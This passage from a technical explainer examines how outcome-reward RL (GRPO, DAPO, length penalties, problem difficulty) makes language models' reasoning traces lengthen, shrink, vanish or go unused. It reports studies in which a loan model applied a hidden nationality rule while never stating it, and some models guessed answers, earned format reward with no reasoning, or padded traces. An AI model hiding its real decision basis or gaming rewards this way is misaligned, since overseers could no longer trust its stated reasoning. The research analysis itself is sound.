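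If the model can tell the two kinds of problem apart, it can learn a separate q for each. The bracket is then −0.05 on easy problems and +0.44 on hard ones, so the model learns to skip reasoning only where it hardly needs it. The mix of problems then affects how fast the model learns but not the result. Real models only partly separate the two kinds. They already write much less on easy problems than on hard ones, but training on one kind can still change their behavior on the other. Experiments that vary the share of easy problems test how strong this effect is.

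The 90% threshold depends on the training method as well as on the assumed numbers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives easy problems more weight. If direct answers are right 98% of the time on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, and the model reasons on half its attempts, then with large groups the break-even share of easy problems falls from 90% to about 69%.

### When neither option earns more

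If reasoning brings no gain and length isn't penalized, the toy model predicts no change. But real training uses a limited number of samples, so chance can favor one option. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this with a policy that chooses among 300 possible responses. Two groups of responses, which they call modes, were always right, and the rest were always wrong. When the modes were the same size, the policy started out right about 96% of the time, much like a model on an easy problem. The two modes earned the same reward, yet over many updates one came to dominate the other. The imbalance was generally worse when each update used fewer samples.

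In Li and colleagues' simulation, a mode that became rare rarely recovered. They called a mode under-sampled when a group was expected to contain less than one example of it. A mode became under-sampled within 1,000 updates in 832 of 900 runs (92.4%), and it recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those cases. The policy can reinforce only the responses it samples, so a rare mode has few chances to earn reward. If the two modes are "reason first" and "answer directly", either could disappear by chance. The simulation does not include a reasoning trace, so it shows only that this can happen, not how often.

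Many developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the one it started from. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Li and colleagues note that the best policy under this penalty preserves the original ratio between the probabilities of any two equally rewarded responses. In the toy model, the best odds of reasoning are the starting odds multiplied by e^((g − c)/β). If a model that reasons 90% of the time then trains only on the toy model's easy problems, the best policy reasons 72% of the time with β = 0.04 and practically never with β = 0.001. A strong enough penalty can therefore preserve reasoning when g is slightly smaller than c.

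### How outcome rewards can leave the trace unused

A model can also keep writing reasoning traces that have little effect on its answers. To find out how often this happens, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. They left out tasks that the untrained model always failed or already solved almost perfectly. For each task, they used GRPO with 20,000 examples, eight responses per example and a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens.

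Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning, tests how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace after each token in turn and ask the model for its answer. If x is the question, z₁…z_k are the first k tokens of the trace and y is the model's final answer, then p_k = π(y|x, z₁…z_k) is the probability of that answer after the cut. With T tokens in the full trace,

causal importance = (1/T) · Σ JS(Bernoulli(p_k) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T)), summed over k from 1 to T

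Bernoulli(p) is a yes-or-no outcome with probability p of yes. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the model's confidence in its answer is the same after the first few tokens as at the end, every term is close to zero.

Suppose instead that the probability of the final answer is 0.25 for the first half of the trace and 0.95 for the second half. With natural logarithms, each term is about 0.29 in the first half and zero in the second, so causal importance is about 0.15. A trace that completes all its useful reasoning in the first tenth and then rechecks the result would score much lower, even though the answer depends on that reasoning. A low score therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model did not use the trace.

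The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word, which leaves z′. They then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the trace to an answer, once with the question and once without it:

sufficiency = 1 if the answer from x and z′ is the same as the answer from z′ alone, and 0 otherwise

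The score for a task is the average over many traces. The measure compares only the two answers, so a task can score high even when its traces leave out steps. A low score means that the traces alone are too vague to follow.

After training, causal importance had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a matrix task, for example, traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate results, even as the answers improved. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

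To check whether the models needed their reasoning traces, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt to answer directly and a limit of zero reasoning tokens. On tasks where the traces had looked unused, with both measures ending below 0.15, the models trained to reason scored 0.053 lower on average than those trained to answer directly, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, they scored 0.18 higher. This comparison is better evidence than either measure alone because both sets of models had a chance to adapt during training.

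Reasoning could still have helped on those tasks. The researchers picked eight of them with scores close to zero, including small sudokus and problems from the board game Go. They fine-tuned the model on a few traces by o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, without training it on the answers. Then they ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

| Expert traces | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
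|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at around 30% with no expert traces and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Some of this improvement may come from what the language model learned about the puzzles from the expert traces. Still, the result shows a limit of the toy model, which treats the gain from reasoning as fixed. Reinforcement learning can respond only to the gain from the traces the language model currently writes. If those traces are poor, training may lead to direct answers that are right 30% of the time, even though better traces would have made accuracy much higher.

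Yu and colleagues also repaired the traces without expert examples, by adding either measure to the reward:

R = outcome reward + α · sufficiency, or R = outcome reward + β · causal importance

Here β is the weight on the new reward, not on the KL penalty. With both weights at 1, the added reward raised the measure it targeted and generally raised the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the trace, but a stricter version of the score that removes paraphrases of the question also rose. The added rewards made the traces more informative, but they gave the model no new information about the task and did not reliably help where its accuracy had started near zero.

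On difficult problems, outcome rewards alone can make models rely more on their reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained models on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Full-scale reasoning models also use their traces on hard questions. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on two sets of difficult exam questions and found that accuracy rose as the models received more of the trace. Yu and colleagues' models had at most 7 billion parameters and had not previously been trained as reasoning models, so the share of unused traces in their experiments may not apply to larger models. But they got both results with the same kind of reward, which suggests that the difference comes from how much the problems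 need reasoning.

### Why reasoning can stay long and do nothing

Training doesn't necessarily remove a reasoning trace that doesn't help. According to the blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, training reinforces whatever accompanied reward, whether or not it caused the reward. This happens because every token in a response is given the same advantage. If a useless sentence is equally common in right and wrong responses, the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out on average, so it stays.

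A model may also keep writing reasoning traces after they stop helping. Early in training, reasoning may help, so the model learns to do it nearly every time. Later, the model may learn to get the answer straight from the question. In the toy model, the gain then falls to zero while q is already close to 1. Without a length penalty, the push is also zero, so the model keeps reasoning. The post's author and a commenter both expect that a length penalty would remove most of this reasoning.

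The post's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, an earlier study that trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to analyze loan applications and then recommend whether to approve each one. The model was not told that the right answer was always to approve Canadians and reject Americans. The reward was up to 2 points for the right recommendation, 0.5 for a valid one and 0.5 for the correct format. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. Its analyses discussed income, age and employment instead.

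For the blog post, Andy Arditi, who co-wrote the study, made the trained model give its recommendation immediately. The model followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that did not ask for an analysis. The post concludes that the model mostly did not need its reasoning and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format.

That conclusion is too strong. About half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the direct answers kept between about half and two-thirds of what the model had learned. The original study also contains evidence against the conclusion. It took 1,200 responses whose analysis did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the question, kept the analysis and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model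 had been ignoring its analysis and reading the nationality directly, nearly all of them should have changed.

The tone of the analysis seems to have conveyed the decision. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the trained model treated a $1,090 shortfall as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American. So the model used its reasoning trace, even though the task doesn't require one. A rule that depends on a single word in the question should be easy to learn without written steps, but nothing in training favored that solution over one that used the analysis.

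The claim that training reinforces whatever accompanied reward has better support in the same study, which also tested other rules, including approving applicants whose income exceeded their expenses and approving those whose expenses exceeded their income. Training tended to make the model use the relevant fact in its analysis more often where doing so had correlated with right answers before training, and less often where it had correlated with wrong ones. A model that brings up a healthy income usually goes on to approve the loan, which is wrong under the second rule, so training favored analyses that discussed something else. The changes were modest, and the judge model that counted them sometimes had to make close calls, but their direction fits the explanation.

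### A training run that stopped writing reasoning

In one experiment, the reasoning disappeared even though the reward did not explicitly favor brevity. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. One run used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without first fine-tuning the model on example traces. The reward was +3 for a right prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus or minus 0.5 each for the thinking tags and the answer label.

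Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but still received the reward for the correct format. Mule and colleagues then penalized responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty. The model wrote more text, but it repeated three or four sentences before its prediction instead of reasoning.

In runs that instead began with fine-tuning on example traces, the model kept writing coherent reasoning when trained with DAPO. With Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, its traces tended to get shorter over time and often became superficial justifications. In some, the model favored an idea because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

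Judging by the accuracy scores, the reward may have done little to reinforce the model's reasoning traces. A prediction counted as right only if the model chose the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Training | Example traces first | Reasoning at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the answer alone | No | None | 77.1% |
| DAPO | No | Disappeared during training | 72.7% |
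| DAPO | Yes | Coherent | 71.4% |
| Dr. GRPO | Yes | Short and often superficial | 71.4% |

The model that learned to give only the answer did best, and the one that kept coherent reasoning did no better than the others. There is no sign that the traces these models could write improved their predictions on this task. Mule and colleagues did not isolate what made the reasoning disappear. Chance may have played a part, since they sampled only four responses per question and used a KL penalty with β = 0.00001, far too weak to hold the model near its starting point. The 3,600-token limit on responses may also have discouraged long traces.

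Reinforcement learning did do better on unfamiliar material. On ideas from outside language processing, the Dr. GRPO model scored 49.1%, and the model that had learned only to answer scored 45.7%. On another research group's test set, the scores were 67.5% and 63.4%. Longer reasoning cannot explain the difference, because the Dr. GRPO model's reasoning traces had become shorter.

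## How the mix of easy and hard training problems changes reasoning

In the toy model, reasoning disappears when training penalizes length and a large enough share of the problems are easy. Developers rarely train on such a mix, because problems the model always solves provide no training signal under GRPO. The experiments therefore compare milder mixes. Some models wrote less after training on easier problems, one wrote increasingly long responses to problems it had already mastered, and some could not learn to reason without easy problems.

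### Why developers drop the easiest and hardest problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on only problems that give GRPO no learning signal. It used 190 competition problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so only the KL penalty acted on the model. Developers therefore tend to remove both kinds of problem. Bounhar and colleagues describe the usual practice as starting training at medium difficulty and moving toward harder problems.

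Filtering out easy problems can remove a lot of data. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) sorted math problems by the length of a correct solution and found that 67.6% took no more than 4,000 tokens. They argue that too many easy problems waste computation and stall learning.

Bounhar and colleagues argue that filtering out easy problems also makes models wordy, because the remaining problems need long solutions and the model learns to associate length with reward. But GRPO compares a response only with other responses to the same problem, so it never compares a long solution to a hard problem with a short solution to an easy one. Filtering can lengthen responses only if longer attempts at the same problem succeed more often, or if habits from hard problems carry over to easy ones.

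They also offer an argument from information theory. Let X be the question, Y the model's final answer and Z_t the first t tokens of its response. Then

H(Y | X, Z_t) − H(Y | X, Z_{t+1}) = I(Y; Y_{t+1} | X, Z_t) ≥ 0

H is the uncertainty about Y, the answer the model will give, and I is the information that the next token gives about Y. On average, an extra token can't increase this uncertainty, even if the token is filler. But a model can become more certain of a wrong answer, so the inequality doesn't show that extra tokens earn more reward.

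Problems the model never solves can lengthen traces under Proximal Policy Optimization, which doesn't compare responses within a group. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 on four olympiad problems that it always got wrong, so every response scored −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the training loss fell. They attribute this to a common setting, λ = 0.95, which makes the influence of the final reward fade by 5% with each token further back, so the reward mostly affects the last 20 or so tokens. Because the loss is averaged over the whole response, a wrong response of 10,000 tokens has about a tenth of the loss of one with 1,000. The same averaging favors short responses when the answer is right.

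Fatemi and colleagues argue that right answers during training lead to shorter traces, regardless of how many steps the problems need. They therefore recommend a second round of training on problems that the model solves at least occasionally, and report that this shortens traces considerably without reducing accuracy.

### Keeping the moderately easy problems

Bounhar and colleagues tested whether training on easier problems could keep reasoning traces short without an explicit length penalty. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which already wrote long traces, and had it attempt each math problem 16 times. They removed the problems it always solved but kept the ones it never solved, and gave moderately easy problems a larger share of the training set than usual. They then trained the model with GRPO for 1,050 updates, using a reward of 1 or 0 and a limit of 16,384 tokens per response.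 A second stage added 255 updates on about 14,500 harder problems, in order of increasing difficulty, with the same token limit.

The table compares the original model with the model after both stages. In these tests, responses could run to 42,000 tokens.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH-Hard (olympiad problems) | 4.6% | 47.4% | 29,642 | 11,612 | −61% |
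| AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 21,090 | 9,368 | −56% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.2% | 70.2% | 8,882 | 6,290 | −29% |
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 95.2% | 5,466 | 3,162 | −42% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 2,074 | 1,950 | −6% |
| GSM-Plus (grade-school math) | 89.1% | 89.0% | 1,792 | 1,893 | +6% |

On the AIME, responses were less than half as long, and the model solved one fewer of the 30 problems. On the project's web page, Bounhar and colleagues report a similar result for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

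Average accuracy over the six sets rose from 61.7% to 68.6%, but all of that gain comes from Omni-MATH-Hard. Without that set, the average falls from 73.1% to 72.8%. The original model's 4.6% on Omni-MATH-Hard is suspiciously low, since a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer scored 35.3% and the larger Qwen model scored only 8.1%. Many of the Qwen models' responses may have hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

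The experiment shows that a model can learn to write much less and stay about as accurate, but it doesn't establish that the easy problems were responsible, because the token limit also penalizes length. A response that reaches 16,384 tokens without an answer scores zero, and early in training more than 15% of responses hit the limit. Suppose 14 of 16 responses to a problem are correct and the other two are cut off. GRPO gives each cut-off response an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one +0.38, which would push the model toward shorter responses whatever the mix of problems.

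The differences across problem sets also suggest that the length limit helped shorten the traces. Traces shrank most on problems where the original model wrote the most and often came near the limit. On grade-school problems, where the original model averaged 1,792 tokens, traces got slightly longer. If easy problems had taught the model that simple questions need little reasoning, traces should have shrunk there too.

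Truncation also makes the gains during training look larger than they are. With a 16,000-token limit, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from about 33% to about 70% during the first stage, but the original model scored 73.3% when it had 42,000 tokens. Most of the rise probably came from the model learning to finish within the limit. In the final tests, the model from the first stage scored 60.0%, four problems fewer than the original, and the second stage raised its score by three problems.

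Bounhar and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to easy problems supplying most of the expected reward, ∫ p·ρ(p) dp, where ρ(p) is the share of training problems with pass rate p. But GRPO responds to differences in reward among answers to the same problem, not to the total reward, so a problem with a 90% pass rate has the same weight as one with a 10% pass rate. Bounhar and colleagues did not include a run with the same token limit but without the extra easy problems, which would have separated the effect of the easy problems from that of the token limit.

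### Short problems can make reasoning learnable

Bounhar and colleagues began with a model that already reasoned, but short problems may be essential for a model that has yet to learn to reason. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove this for their task, in which the model follows a chain of links to its end. An example is simple if it starts close to the end. They define the *s-simplicity mass* of a training set as the share of examples that start within s links of the end. If 20% of the examples start at most three links away, the 3-simplicity mass is 0.2.

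Their positive theorem covers chains of n points in which a share c of the examples start within a fixed distance s. The other examples must all start far away, beyond a fixed fraction of the chain's length. The theorem says that after a training time of order

n² / (c·ε²)

each step the model takes goes forward along the chain with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds for starting points at any distance, including distances absent from training. Doubling the length of the chains quadruples the bound, and halving the share of short examples doubles it. Ran-Milo and colleagues think the gap between near and far examples is needed only for their proof, since training also worked in experiments without one.

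The negative theorem covers training sets in which every example starts beyond some fixed fraction of the chain. Until a training time of ε²·e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant, the probabilities of the model's possible responses stay within ε of where they started. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two versions give to any set of responses.)

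The delay is exponential in the chain's length because early mistakes erase the learning signal. If h is the chance that an attempt jumps off course at least once, and S is the chance of a right answer when it doesn't, then

chance of a right answer = (1 − h)·S + h/2

The last term is h/2 because a jump leaves the result to chance. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of a jump. An attempt with three steps has a 73% chance of avoiding any jumps, but an attempt with 50 steps has only a 0.5% chance.

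The proofs use a simplified one-layer model, assume exact gradients, and let only some of the weights change. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore checked their results on ordinary language models, using systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. They rewarded the right answer and the right format during training, then tested on the hardest level, which was level 15 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and level 20 for a small model they had pretrained on worked solutions to easier versions of the task.

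| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Small pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| Every level up to the hardest | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier levels only (up to 10 and 17) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Both models did far better on the hardest problems after training on easier ones, even when they had never trained on the hardest level. Variety alone doesn't explain this, because including simple problems still helped a lot when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training fixed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

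However, training only on very simple problems failed, even though the positive theorem allows it to work, since c can equal 1. Training the real models therefore required something that training the simplified model did not. One likely reason is that a direct answer and a reasoning step are the same action in the chain task. One link from the end, a single step forward is the answer, and that same step is useful anywhere on a longer chain. A language model instead chooses between starting a trace and starting an answer, so practice at answering directly can make it less likely to reason.

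The two studies also mean different things by "easy". In Bounhar and colleagues' study, an easy problem is one that a trained reasoning model usually solves after writing a trace. Ran-Milo and colleagues use problems that take few steps to train a model that can barely reason yet. The results are therefore compatible, since short problems can help a model learn to reason, and fairly easy ones may later help it reason more briefly. Neither group trained a model mostly on problems that need no written steps, where the toy model predicts that reasoning disappears.

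### Changing the difficulty and measuring trace length

Both effects appear in one set of experiments in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025). They built three training sets of about 8,000 math problems each. The easy set combined GSM8K with the lowest of MATH's five difficulty levels, the medium set covered levels 1 to 4, and the hard set covered levels 3 to 5. They trained two models on each set with GRPO, directly after pretraining, and rewarded only correct answers.

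Qwen-2.5-7B, which already showed habits such as checking its work, was less accurate and wrote shorter responses when trained on easier problems. On the easy set, its responses became shorter during training. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, did best when trained on the easy set. On the hard set, it rarely answered correctly, and its responses grew much longer without becoming more accurate. Zeng and colleagues saw Mistral-7B produce incoherent text in mixed languages in another run, so its longer responses were probably not better reasoning.

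Of the results here, the Qwen result comes closest to directly testing whether easy problems reduce reasoning, and it supports the idea. The test is imperfect because GSM8K word problems differ from competition problems in style as well as difficulty. The model also continued to write out solutions, although they became shorter.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* avoids the difference in style by taking all its problems from one collection, MATH, and sorting them by how the model did in eight attempts. The table gives average accuracy on five math tests after training on each subset.

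| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9% | 36.1% |
| All eight attempts right | 33.6% | 43.0% |
| At least one right | 38.1% | 47.6% |
| None right | 31.9% | 35.5% |
| Full set | 37.6% | 46.7% |

Training on even the easiest subset improved both models. Problems that a model always solves provide no learning signal, but eight attempts are too few to identify them. When the researchers trained on ten of the "easy" problems one at a time, the starting pass rates were between 70% and 88%. Filters based on a handful of attempts therefore also discard many problems that the model could still learn from.

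The researchers say that responses got shorter after training on easy problems and longer after training on hard ones. They looked for changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into components and shows which words activate each one. Easy problems strengthened components that respond to an equals sign before a result or to phrases such as "There are 9 such numbers". Medium problems strengthened components for words such as "substituting" and "simplifying", and hard ones strengthened components for "therefore", "so" and "is". This suggests that the extra length from hard problems was partly filler. But the researchers chose the components that changed most, so these examples may not be typical.

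The largest loss of reasoning in that study came from training on a hard problem, a geometry question with the answer 40. The model earned reward for giving the number without any working. Over 58 updates on this one problem, average response length on the tests fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%, mostly after the responses had become short.

GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes, and here the rare success was a guess. The model's written attempts at the problem were nearly always wrong, so the gain from reasoning was probably negative. This gain is what matters in the toy model, and it can be low or negative when a problem is far too hard as well as when it is easy. Other hard problems did not cause this harm. Training on one of them raised MATH-500 accuracy from 64.0% to 71.4%. Training on any one of the ten easy problems also raised accuracy,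 by 1 to 4.6 points.

Tang and colleagues trained models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. As training continued, responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model got right on its first attempt, a pattern they call *length inertia*. This is the main evidence against the idea that models write less on problems they have mastered. But some of the growth could come from a change in the questions. If the researchers selected these questions anew from each batch, as their description suggests, the set would include harder ones as the model improved, and those take longer to solve.

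Two settings unrelated to difficulty strongly affected response length in their experiments on the smaller model. Responses grew longer when training weighted every token equally, which made longer responses count for more, but stayed about the same length when training weighted every response equally. Raising the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response but barely improved the reward. These settings can therefore outweigh the effect of difficulty on trace length. Zeng and colleagues' finding that Qwen wrote less on easy problems is more convincing because it held even though every token in a group had equal weight.

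### Ordinary text as a mostly easy task

Before any of this training, a language model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. Most of those predictions need no reasoning. After "the person is run", for example, the next token is almost certainly "ning". Reasoning before each token would usually improve the predictions very little, much as it would on a training set of easy problems.

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Quiet-STaR*. They continued training Mistral 7B on web text and had it write a short hidden thought after every token. A small added network set the relative weights of the predictions made with and without the thought. Each thought's reward was the log-probability the model assigned to the next few tokens of the real text after that thought, minus the average for other thoughts at the same point.

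The thoughts barely improved predictions on average. They mostly helped with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Training on web pages with a lot of math still raised accuracy on questions, from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense, without training on either test. Training on more general web text raised accuracy less, to 8.1% and 42.6%, which fits the idea that reasoning is useful less often in ordinary text.

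Later methods save computation by reasoning only where prediction is hard. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to measure uncertainty at each position in a collection of competition problems and solutions, and dropped the positions with low uncertainty. At the remaining positions, a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 wrote a reasoning trace and then predicted the next token, receiving a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the text. The table shows prediction accuracy at positions above each of three uncertainty thresholds.

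| Prediction method | Entropy above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before this training | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| With a trace, before this training | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| With a trace, after this training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

At the start of training, writing a reasoning trace lowered the model's score by up to 38 points, presumably because it had never used one for this task. If the model had been free to answer directly, an outcome reward would have taught it to stop reasoning long before its traces became useful. Because it had to write a trace every time, training could improve the traces until the model scored three to four points higher with them than when it answered directly.

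Uncertainty is only a rough guide to where reasoning will help. The next word may be a stranger's name, which is hard to predict however long the model thinks. *RLP* (2025) instead rewards the gain itself:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p̄ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't think first. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 98% to 99%, the reward is 0.01, but if it raises it from 10% to 30%, the reward is 1.10. The reward is close to zero both for easy tokens and for tokens that reasoning can't help predict, so the method works on ordinary text without a filter.

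Other methods change how the model thinks or how training introduces thinking. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the idea to models that repeat an internal computation instead of writing a reasoning trace, and trains mainly on the positions where a teacher model is most uncertain. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first inserts written thoughts into half of a text corpus and fine-tunes the model on that half. It then uses reinforcement learning on the other half to improve the model's own thoughts.

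In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the easy tokens in training, but the model learns them by ordinary next-token prediction. It reasons only about a small selection of tokens, which shifts from easier to harder during training. The target length for the reasoning traces shrinks over time. The length reward is highest at the target and falls to zero for an empty trace, so the model can't earn it by skipping reasoning. In the best case, they report 65% better next-token prediction than earlier methods with 21% of the reasoning length.

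Plain next-token prediction can badly damage a model that already reasons. When Dong and colleagues continued to train their version of R1 this way on the same math text, its score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, and further reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0%. The version trained to reason about the next token scored 56.3%, and 58.3% after the same reinforcement learning. The text consisted of finished solutions, so plain prediction may have taught the model to write textbook-style solutions instead of its own long reasoning traces. Dong and colleagues did not report trace lengths for that model, so it could also have lost the ability in some other way.

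## How length costs and learned switches change the amount of reasoning

In the toy model, reasoning disappears only when the penalty for writing a trace exceeds the reward it adds. Many developers add such a penalty on purpose, because long traces are slow and expensive to generate. Others add one unintentionally, by limiting response length or by averaging the training signal over tokens. Penalizing backtracking in ratings may have a similar effect. Developers can also train a model to choose whether to write a trace, but this training often pushes the model toward always or never writing one.

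### A penalty for every token

The simplest length cost subtracts a fixed amount of reward per token. Suppose a model answers an easy problem correctly all eight times, using 200 tokens in four responses and 800 in the other four. A penalty of 0.0001 per token gives rewards of 0.98 and 0.92. GRPO turns this difference into advantages of +1 for the short responses and −1 for the long ones, as in the earlier example of a group with only right answers. A penalty ten times smaller would produce the same advantages.

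Now suppose the problem is hard, so that three of the four long responses are right but only one of the four short ones is. The table gives the average advantage for each length.

| Penalty per token | Easy problem, short | Easy problem, long | Hard problem, short | Hard problem, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.00001 | +1 | −1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.0001 | +1 | −1 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
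| 0.001 | +1 | −1 | +0.11 | −0.11 |

The size of the penalty matters only on the hard problem, where reasoning brings a gain of 50 points. The penalty outweighs that gain only at 0.001 per token, where the penalty for the extra 600 tokens is 0.6. This kind of penalty never lengthens traces, but they can still grow on hard problems if longer attempts succeed more often.

The result for the easy problem depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be ±0.03 for a penalty of 0.0001 and ±0.003 for one of 0.00001, so a small penalty would have a small effect.

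Researchers have also designed penalties that adapt to the problem. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compare several, including RLOO-LP and ALP:

- RLOO-LP: reward = correctness × (1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation))
- ALP: reward = correctness − β · length · max(pass rate, 1/G)

Correctness is 1 or 0, α and β set the strength of the penalty, and G is the number of responses in the group. In RLOO-LP, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct responses to the same problem. A pair of correct responses with 200 and 800 tokens would therefore get the same penalties as a pair with 2,000 and 8,000. ALP penalizes each token more on easy problems. With β at 0.0001 and groups of eight, the penalty for an 800-token response is 0.08 if all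 eight responses are correct, but 0.01 if only one is.

### A limit on response length

Every training run has a maximum response length, and a response that reaches it without an answer usually gets no reward. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned both on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained them with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a limit of 16,000 tokens. The models' responses grew until many hit the limit without an answer, which lowered accuracy. The share of responses that hit the limit then leveled off below 100%, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that the limit had begun to act as a length penalty.

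If traces are already close to the limit, the penalty takes effect immediately. In a GRPO run in *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), responses to MATH-500 problems first shrank to about 3,500 tokens as the model stopped writing responses that the limit would cut off, then gradually grew again.

A length limit mainly shortens traces close to it, as in Bounhar and colleagues' run. The pressure to shorten is strongest on problems the model usually solves, because GRPO heavily penalizes a rare cut-off response there.

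A higher token limit doesn't always produce a better model. Yeo and colleagues compared limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens with the same number of training samples, and the model with the 8,000-token limit did best. They suggest that models need more training to learn to use a larger limit.

### Rewarding longer wrong answers

To keep response lengths stable, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward that gives right answers a higher score when they are short and wrong answers a smaller penalty when they are long. Any response that reaches the length limit gets a separate penalty. The reward thus favors short traces on easy problems, where most answers are right, and long ones on hard problems, where most are wrong. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's response length and training accuracy became more stable, and its test scores improved.

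Traces also became longer as the reward for a right answer fell relative to the reward for a wrong one, which Yeo and colleagues interpret as learned risk aversion. For example, if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering has a positive expected reward once the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If they earn 0.5 and −1.5, the threshold is 75%, so the model benefits from reasoning for longer before it answers.

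But longer traces did not always contain better reasoning. After enough training, the model began to pad its traces on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. Yeo and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing repeated phrases.

### Averaging over tokens

GRPO's original formula contains a less visible length cost. It averages the training signal over the tokens of each response, so each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by the response's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this favors short responses among the right ones and long responses among the wrong ones. The table gives the weight per token, multiplied by 1,000, for groups of eight responses.

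| Right answers in group | Right, 200 tokens | Right, 800 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens | Wrong, 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 (easy) | +1.9 | +0.5 | −13.2 | −3.3 |
| 1 of 8 (hard) | +13.2 | +3.3 | −1.9 | −0.5 |

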